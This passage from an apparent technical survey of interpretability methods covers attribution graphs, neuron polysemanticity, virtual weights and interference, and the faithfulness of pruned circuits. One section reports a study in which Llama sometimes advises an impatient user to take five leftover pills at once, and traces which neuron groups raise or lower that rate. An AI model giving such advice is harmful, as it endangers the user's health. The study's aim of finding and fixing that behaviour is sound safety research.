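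*ADAG* sorted the neurons from all the questions about capitals into 64 groups and then set each group to zero, without choosing a strength for each one. For the Dallas question, "Austin" normally has a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. For 22 of the 25 groups the paper lists for this question, zeroing the group left "Austin" at 94% or more.

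Removing the first of these groups had the same effect on other questions. When the correct answer was "Sacramento", the removal made "California" the top answer, with 87.1%. Results for the step from city to state were less consistent. Removing the group labelled "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points lower than after most other removals. Either the model has other ways to get from Los Angeles to California, or the grouping missed some of the neurons involved. These tests also record only the final answer, so they add evidence about nodes but not about edges.

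*ADAG* also studies a safety problem. Given a prompt in which an impatient user has five pills left over from breakfast, Llama sometimes recommends taking them all at once. *ADAG* traces 150 variants of the prompt, sorts the neurons into 20 groups, and generates 50 answers to the original prompt with each group set to zero or doubled. With no group changed, 28% of the answers gave harmful advice.

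| Group | Correlation with harmful advice across variants | Harmful answers with the group at zero | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

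The correlations compare each group's attribution score with how often each variant produced harmful advice. For the first two groups, they agree with the intervention results. Removing the first group, which responds to the word "pills", more than tripled the rate of harmful advice, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling the second group, which responds to the word "ridiculous", had a similar effect on harmful advice.

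Removing either of the next two groups eliminated the harmful answers, even though a higher score for each group was correlated with less harmful advice. The researchers suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" group is mainly involved in following instructions in general. If so, the model needs it to produce both harmful and safe advice, which a reader would not expect from the correlation or the label.

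## How many neurons a graph can leave out, and whether each has one role

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap showed that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps produce the word "John" for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Every arrow in a graph for either prompt could be correct, but a reader who labelled the neuron "password cracking" from the first graph would misread the second.

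A graph's arrows can be causally correct even if its neuron labels don't keep their meaning on other inputs, because ablating a neuron has the same effect whatever its label. But readers need the labels to turn a list of numbered neurons into an account such as "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin", and to predict what those neurons will do on the next prompt.

### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, have to represent three concepts. The network can place the concepts 120 degrees apart:

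concept 1 = (1, 0)  concept 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)  concept 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two neurons' values by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. If only concept 1 is present, its check gives 1, while the check for concept 2 gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so concept 2 is not falsely detected. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the neurons' values are (0.5, 0.87) and each check gives 0.5 instead of 1. This interference does little harm when concepts are rare. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more appear on only about 0.03%. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that frequent or safety-critical concepts may need cleaner directions.

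The first neuron in this example is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. An arrow from this neuron to a later one may be correct on an input with concept 1, but the neuron's label, "concept 1", is wrong when an input contains concept 2.

Early measurements made neurons look like poor units of analysis. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying anything, which is why they trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

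*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts that toy networks exhibit superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes and learned dictionaries can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) identified one such cause in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between uses of one word with different meanings than between different words with the same meaning. Between 18% and 36% of sparse autoencoder features also blended senses, so switching from neurons to features doesn't guarantee stable labels.

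### The case that most neurons have one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

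His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one role and acquires related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it detect only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main role and about 7% have two related roles, while 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The gated neurons described earlier have activation SiLU(z) × u, so z = 3 and u = 2 give about 5.7, while z = 3 and u = −2 give about −5.7. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise add, so the two poles can have different roles. The "John" neuron,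 for example, acts through negative activations.

If each of the 23 neurons in the Dallas graph independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. Most of the exceptions would have two related jobs, so a label naming only one would be incomplete rather than wrong. Of the 257 neurons above the threshold, about 5 to 10 would be of the kind nobody yet understands.

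Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as consistent in meaning as transcoder features when judged on their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron. A graph could show all three correctly, but none of their individual labels would explain the answer.

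Weakly active neurons can also have arrows with large weights. An activation of 0.2 with a slope of 5 gives the same weight as an activation of 5 with a slope of 0.2. Anyone relying on a label drawn from a neuron's strongest examples should check how strongly the neuron fired on the prompt being studied.

### Sorting a neuron's uses by its circuits

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, puts less weight on whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. It traces which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output. Together these form a subcircuit, and the study groups similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one role.

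One example is a neuron that usually fires for Colorado and occasionally for tornadoes. If Denver neurons drive it in one text and ski-resort neurons drive it in another, but later neurons use its output to promote place names both times, it plays the same role in both. It plays a different role when storm neurons drive it and weather neurons use its output.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where labels are most reliable.

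This suggests reading a neuron's role from its arrows on each prompt instead of giving it a permanent label. But Tigges and colleagues relied on attribution tools, and wrong arrows could assign a firing to the wrong mode.

They also checked whether short descriptions of neurons predict new activations. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they simulated the neuron's strong activations from its description and recovered 73% of the restorable damage caused by ablating it.

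Both results depend on the texts tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, on odd tokens that make models misbehave, and on prompts written to defeat safeguards. These tests are sensible because labels from ordinary text are most likely to fail on unusual prompts, like the scrambled one that filled Anthropic's feature graph with error nodes.

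### What a neuron contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, judged neurons by their outputs as well as their inputs. They explain that an MLP neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so only the size and sign of its contribution can change between prompts. A label based on output is therefore more likely to apply to other prompts than one based on input.

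Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors using the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, the lens identifies a direction inside the model. Shone and Dunlap then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

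The 1% figure is compatible with many neurons having several unrelated triggers. The "John" neuron contributes only "John" to both prompts, so it doesn't count as contributing two concepts at once. Its automated description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention "John". A graph could reasonably give each node two labels, one for what activated it on the prompt and one for what it contributed.

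The lens is also an average of slopes over many token positions, while an arrow in a graph uses the slope for one prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt this average. A later neuron may therefore respond to part of the vector that the lens's reading leaves out.

Part 2 tests whether neurons chosen by these readings are useful on other text. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

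Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The labels can therefore be meaningful even when no single neuron is necessary.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that shows how such sharing works. The neurons, each in a different layer, promote words that start with a vowel after "an". Setting all six to zero changes the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

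On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the group changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. In the reverse test, they kept the group and removed the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, except for four that rank among the most important in their layers on more than 20% of prompts of all kinds. The median was only 0.053. They then tried every subset of the group on 100 prompts, with the rest of those layers still switched off:

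| Members of the group left active | Mean KL divergence from the normal prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest (layer 14) and its best partner (layer 5) | 0.07 |
| The other four, without those two | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A graph with just the two neurons in the third row would account for the prediction almost perfectly. It would also wrongly suggest that removing the layer 14 neuron would greatly change the prediction, because it leaves out the neurons that compensate. Testing the six neurons one at a time would lead to the opposite mistake, leaving them all out. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

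The group also has a consistent role. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full discovered group passed the tests for being necessary and sufficient, 99.7% ended in the article "an". But groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues point out that they examined only the last token position and could have missed other groups, so 10.3% is not an upper limit.

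### The number of neurons needed per token

Measurements over ordinary text give much larger neuron counts than the circuits for single behaviours. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

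*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. That percentage implies about 500 untouched neurons in each layer, more than the 320 selected ones. Ranking both kinds together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

The inneratom-ai study asked how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

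| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share grew about 20-fold (36 × 21.5 / 37.9). Part of this increase may come from the test. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase allows them a smaller absolute rise.

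These larger counts are for preserving everything the model predicts about ordinary text, so they are consistent with the small circuits found for narrower tasks. Arora and colleagues kept 257 neurons to explain one answer, and the 18-neuron agreement circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) performs nearly as well as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. The larger counts also come from ranking neurons by how strongly they activate, and ranking them by influence on the output might require fewer.

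The counts show how much of the computation a readable graph leaves out. Because the graph's arrows come from gradients, omitting neurons doesn't inflate the remaining weights, as omitting a cause can in a regression. But the omitted neurons' combined effect may still be large. The Dallas graph included only neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total. Two hundred neurons contributing 0.49% each would be left out, though together they would account for 98% of the total. Reporting the combined contribution of the omitted neurons, with positive and negative parts separate, would show whether this had happened.

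### What a small rise in average loss can hide

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the average loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. Suppose one token in 300 follows "an", and losing the six neurons raises the loss there by 5, in line with the KL divergence that Shilov and colleagues measured. The average then rises by 5/300, or about 0.017, which is less than 1%. A model could lose three behaviours of this size completely and still stay within a 2.9% limit.

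Rarer behaviours are even easier to miss. If a model refuses dangerous requests on one token in 100,000, a rise of 10 in the loss on those tokens adds only 0.0001 to the average. The 92.2% of neurons set to zero could therefore include all those needed for refusal, and the reported figure would barely change. To find out, researchers would have to keep the same neurons and measure refusal directly.

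Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, raised a similar concern about sparse autoencoders. He argued that a method could capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

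## Connections weighted by how often units fire together

An attribution graph for one prompt doesn't show how the same units affect each other on other prompts. Researchers have therefore tried to draw one graph for all inputs, taking the arrows from the network's fixed weights and using recorded activity to decide which arrows matter. Using recorded activity brings back the problem of common causes from path analysis.

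*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives an example of why a general graph would be useful. Patching on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. But it can't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether some Polish surnames don't.

### Virtual weights

When a unit fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A later unit reads the stream by multiplying it by another fixed vector. The virtual weight between source i and target j is the dot product of the two:

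V_ij = (vector that i writes) · (vector that j reads)

If i writes (1, 2) and j reads with (0.5, 1), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. An activation of 3 in i then adds 7.5 to j's input. The virtual weight is the same for every prompt, though the activation varies.

A virtual weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so it leaves out whatever attention heads carry between token positions. For Llama's gated neurons, no single number describes the connection, because the effect of a source also depends on the rest of the input.

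Fixed weights can still be informative. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports an attempt to work out what nine features in GPT-2 small respond to without looking at the text that activated them. The researchers traced one feature back to earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. The activating text, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess. But they had also used activations on the hidden text to choose which connections to follow, so the weights alone didn't produce the answer.

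### Interference

Superposition creates virtual weights that have no useful role, called interference weights. In the earlier example of three concepts placed 120 degrees apart, a unit that writes in the direction of concept 1 has a virtual weight of −0.5 to a unit that reads concept 2, even if the network never uses one concept to work out the other. Interference weights can be large between units that never act together, because they then cause no error for training to reduce.

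Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games connected it to many features with no clear relation to games. They then examined 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together on those tokens. They call this only suggestive, because the features might fire together in other text.

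Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the writing and reading directions of about 620 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small. Ignoring the sign, 140,927 pairs had a cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected if the directions were random. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation could arise because one neuron drives the other, or because both respond to the same words. Wang writes that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic", and the neuron-level connections remain largely untested.

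### Correcting for co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by combining each virtual weight with records of when the two features fire. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i if a_j > 0, otherwise 0]

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over all tokens in a dataset. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

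TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Suppose that on four tokens the source has activations of 5, 0, 0 and 2, and the target has 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average product is 6/4 = 1.5 and the target's average is 1, so the co-activation ratio is 1.5. The source's strongest activation, 5, does not affect the ratio because the target is inactive on that token. ERA would multiply the virtual weight by only 2/4 = 0.5, because it averages over all four tokens, including those where the target is inactive. It therefore gives lower scores to connections into features that rarely fire.

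The correction can reverse the order of two connections:

| Pair | Virtual weight | Co-activation ratio | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly active together | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

For the feature that names games, sorting by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the method does more than remove large interference weights.

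The ranking now depends on the data as well as on the network. If the first pair in the table had a ratio of 1 on a different collection of text, it would score 5 and come first, even though no weight had changed. This change would be correct, because TWERA measures how much the source directly adds to the target's input on average when the target fires, and that average differs between collections. As a result, a graph built from ordinary web pages may leave out a connection that matters only for computer code.

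Ameisen and colleagues also restricted the graph to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and found that most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for a number ending in 5.

### Shared inputs and inhibition

Two units can fire together because they share an input, even if neither drives the other. Suppose units i and j both read the word "Texas" directly from its token embedding. On that word, i has an activation of 20, and the embedding adds 50 to j's input. If overlapping directions happen to create a virtual weight of 0.1 from i to j, i adds another 2 to that input.

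The TWERA score of 2 correctly measures i's contribution, but removing i lowers j's input only from 52 to 50, so i is hardly the reason j fires. The score would also be 2 if i were j's only input. Multiplying by the virtual weight at least ensures that a pair with no direct connection scores zero, whereas a graph based on co-activation alone would show a strong arrow between i and j even if their virtual weight were zero.

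Inhibition causes the opposite error. Suppose j receives 3 from its other inputs, and i has an activation of 1 when it fires and a virtual weight of −5 to j. When i fires, j's total input is 3 − 5 = −2, so j stays off. When i doesn't fire, j has an activation of 3. The two never fire together, so E[a_i a_j] and TWERA are both zero, even though i completely controls whether j fires. With a virtual weight of −1, j would still fire at 2 when i fires, and TWERA would be −1. A unit that reliably switches another off therefore scores closer to zero than one that only weakens it.

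Single-prompt graphs similarly miss suppressed features. In the sample of 1,000 features, large negative weights were especially common between features that never fired together. Some of these weights may be interference and others may be working inhibitory connections. Co-activation can't distinguish the two, but removing the source feature and checking whether the target switches on would.

Real neurons can also have negative activations, which the formula doesn't handle well. If a Llama neuron's activation is 3 on half of all tokens and −3 on the other half, its average is zero and TWERA is undefined. One fix is to score the neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

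### Testing the scores where the answer is known

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in networks small enough to test every weight. One network had to imitate a known calculation on 128 features while passing them all through 16 dimensions. They counted a virtual weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and compared scores that are easier to compute against that standard.

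They found another way to tell real weights from interference weights in a simpler network, which they trained twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

Arora and colleagues rebuilt the 128-feature network to test Matryoshka attribution, their method of learning scores by training. They also tested expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path. Both methods were far better at identifying the known real weights than weight size, ERA, TWERA or the frequency of firing together. Keeping only the weights with the highest learned scores gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the discarded weights had been making the network worse. The loss comparison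 favoured Matryoshka attribution, which is trained to minimise the same loss, but neither method was trained on the list of real weights.

### Every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English and computer code, and left out normalisation so that each path through the network would be a fixed product of weights. They expressed the MLP as 4,096 transcoder features, plus an error term for what the transcoder missed, and then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

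They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

With s = 1, a weight of 5 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00125. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125, a hundred times as much. For weights into features, they recalculated the feature's activation without the weight. In the inhibition example, this would record the change from 0 to 3 that TWERA misses.

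Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation than measuring effectiveness, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Effectiveness was measured for every weight on about 537 million tokens, but for most types of weight, helpfulness was measured only for samples of the weights, using a billion tokens.

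In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful whenever it has an effect, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second, behind "T". The path from "IN" to "utions" involves no transcoder, so poorly chosen features can't explain the misleading weight.

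Some large weights are helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But across the weights from "IN", size was only weakly related to helpfulness.

Effectiveness was a better guide, but only at the extremes. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness closely resembled a version of expected attribution adjusted for inhibition, so a very high co-activation score is probably also a sign that a connection is useful, while a middling one is little evidence either way.

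A feature that fires on line breaks in code shows that inhibition can be the important part of a mechanism. Earlier code tokens activate the feature through attention. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but position has little net effect because it also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Strong negative weights from spaces and similar tokens keep the feature from firing in the wrong places. TWERA would give those negative weights scores close to zero, because the feature seldom fires on the tokens they come from.

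### How many connections remain

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 for the full model:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Removing weights by size did far more damage. But keeping 15% of the 331 million connections still leaves about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many connections as the original model has parameters, seriously harmed its predictions. A small average rise could also hide the loss of a rare behaviour, as with the neuron counts in the previous section.

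A better score probably wouldn't shrink the graph much. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these helped very little. The most helpful 2.43% of weights supplied 90% of the total helpfulness, but preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more or less damage.

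Harmful weights are still causal connections. The weight from "IN" to "utions" raises the logit for "utions" whenever "IN" appears, so a graph meant to predict everything the network does should include it. Leaving it out makes more sense in a graph of what the network has usefully learned. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. If that is right, a graph without interference would be least reliable on inputs designed to exploit interference.

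Turner and colleagues expect better units to help more than better scores. Suppose any of 100 tokens that end a word can precede any of 100 tokens that begin one. Connecting them directly takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. All of these weights are useful, so no filter should remove any. With a single "end of word" unit between the two groups, the same pattern takes 200 weights.

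## Small circuits that perform well but misdescribe the network

Filtering the connections of an ordinary network can still leave millions of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead trained transformers to have few connections, and found circuits small enough to draw in full. But a replication in early 2026 showed that such circuits can perform a task well while working differently from the network they came from. The problem could affect any method that searches for the smallest set of units that scores well.

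### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this also guarantees that the model has no interference weights. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models (those with mostly nonzero weights) of similar ability.

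The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that performed well enough. Their nodes are very fine-grained, for example one neuron or one coordinate that a layer reads. Each node has a learned score that determines whether it runs normally or stays fixed at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the scores to minimise

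task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k is the penalty for each node. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests of necessity as well as sufficiency.

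The strongest evidence came from a circuit that counts how deeply a list is nested, because it predicted a mistake by the unpruned model. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the circuit should fail on long lists. The unpruned model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability.

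### The replication

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun-choice tasks. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

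Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a task that training would not have taught the model. The real task was to continue "when rita was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 nodes for similar performance on the real task. The nonsense circuit could use the model's real representation of gender, but it connected that representation to words that make no sense in that position. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes. But a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit and its score would see no sign that anything was wrong.

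The circuit for the real pronoun task was also missing a step. In the original model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes fired strongly on names and barely on other words. Suppose the name has a value of 7 and the six other tokens have values of zero. Equal attention averages these to 7 / 7 = 1, which still carries the name's gender, and later steps can amplify it. A diagram of this circuit would leave out how the original model finds the name.

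Some nodes took on a different role after pruning. In a circuit for sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", one node's activation at the last token indicated the gender of the first name, and the node suppressed "him" when that name was female. In the original model, that activation didn't depend on the first name. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

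Removing some of a node's inputs can produce a circuit that performs well but misdescribes the network. Suppose a node adds two inputs, one that is 1 for female names and −1 for male names, and another that is always its negative. The node is always 0 in the full network, but ablating the second input makes it distinguish female from male names perfectly. Researchers can easily check for this by comparing each node's activations before and after pruning.

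### Two rules that fit the same prompts

Drori's pruning prompts for the sentences with two names always paired a male name with a female one. Two different rules give the right answer on all such prompts:

| Names in the sentence | Right pronoun | Match the first name's gender | Use the opposite of the second name's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita, then Alex | her | her | her |
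| Leo, then Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita, then Mia | her | her | him |

The rules give the same output on the first two kinds of prompt and differ only on the last two. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on one model, varying the random starting point and data order, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, as the second rule predicts. The original model gave the right pronoun 81% probability on average in these same-gender prompts, compared with 89% when the genders differed.

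Drori concludes that the original model must have used the first rule. This is probably true of its main mechanism, but the drop from 89% to 81% means there may also be a weaker mechanism that follows the second rule. If so, pruning sometimes isolated a minor part of the network that looked like the whole explanation. Either way, two circuits with equally good scores can make opposite predictions on new sentences, and which one pruning finds can depend on the random seed.

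uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, made a similar check on published circuits by looking for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model differ most. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name failed this test, as did the one for completing the documentation of a Python function. Both had been found mainly by patching, so the problem isn't limited to learned pruning.

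### How normalisation amplifies what remains

A few nodes can score well because of the final normalisation. Ablation shrinks its divisor, which also explains some self-repair. Pruning shrinks the divisor much more because it removes so many nodes.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.2 toward the right answer, for a total of 4, and normalisation divides this by 10 to give 0.4. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes has a total of 0.4, but if the divisor also falls to 1, the result is still 0.4. The two nodes seem to account for the whole result, although they supplied only a tenth of the original signal.

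To prevent this, Drori saved the divisors from the original model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then give 0.4 / 10 = 0.04. Freezing the divisors led to much larger circuits for the same loss, which suggests that amplification had been making the circuits look smaller than they should. It also made circuits from the larger of two models more accurate on same-gender sentences, but made those from the smaller model less accurate. Drori still thinks freezing is the right choice in principle. He cautions that the 100 runs on each model shared one set of tuned pruning settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected them all.

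Another step in Gao and colleagues' method could hide a weak signal. After pruning, they rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### Units that cancel

Good performance can also come from removing units that cancel each other. Consider an output that depends on three units, each with a value of 1:

y = A − B + C = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1

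With zero ablation, each possible circuit gives the following output:

| Units kept | Output y |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | −1 |
| C | 1 |
| None | 0 |

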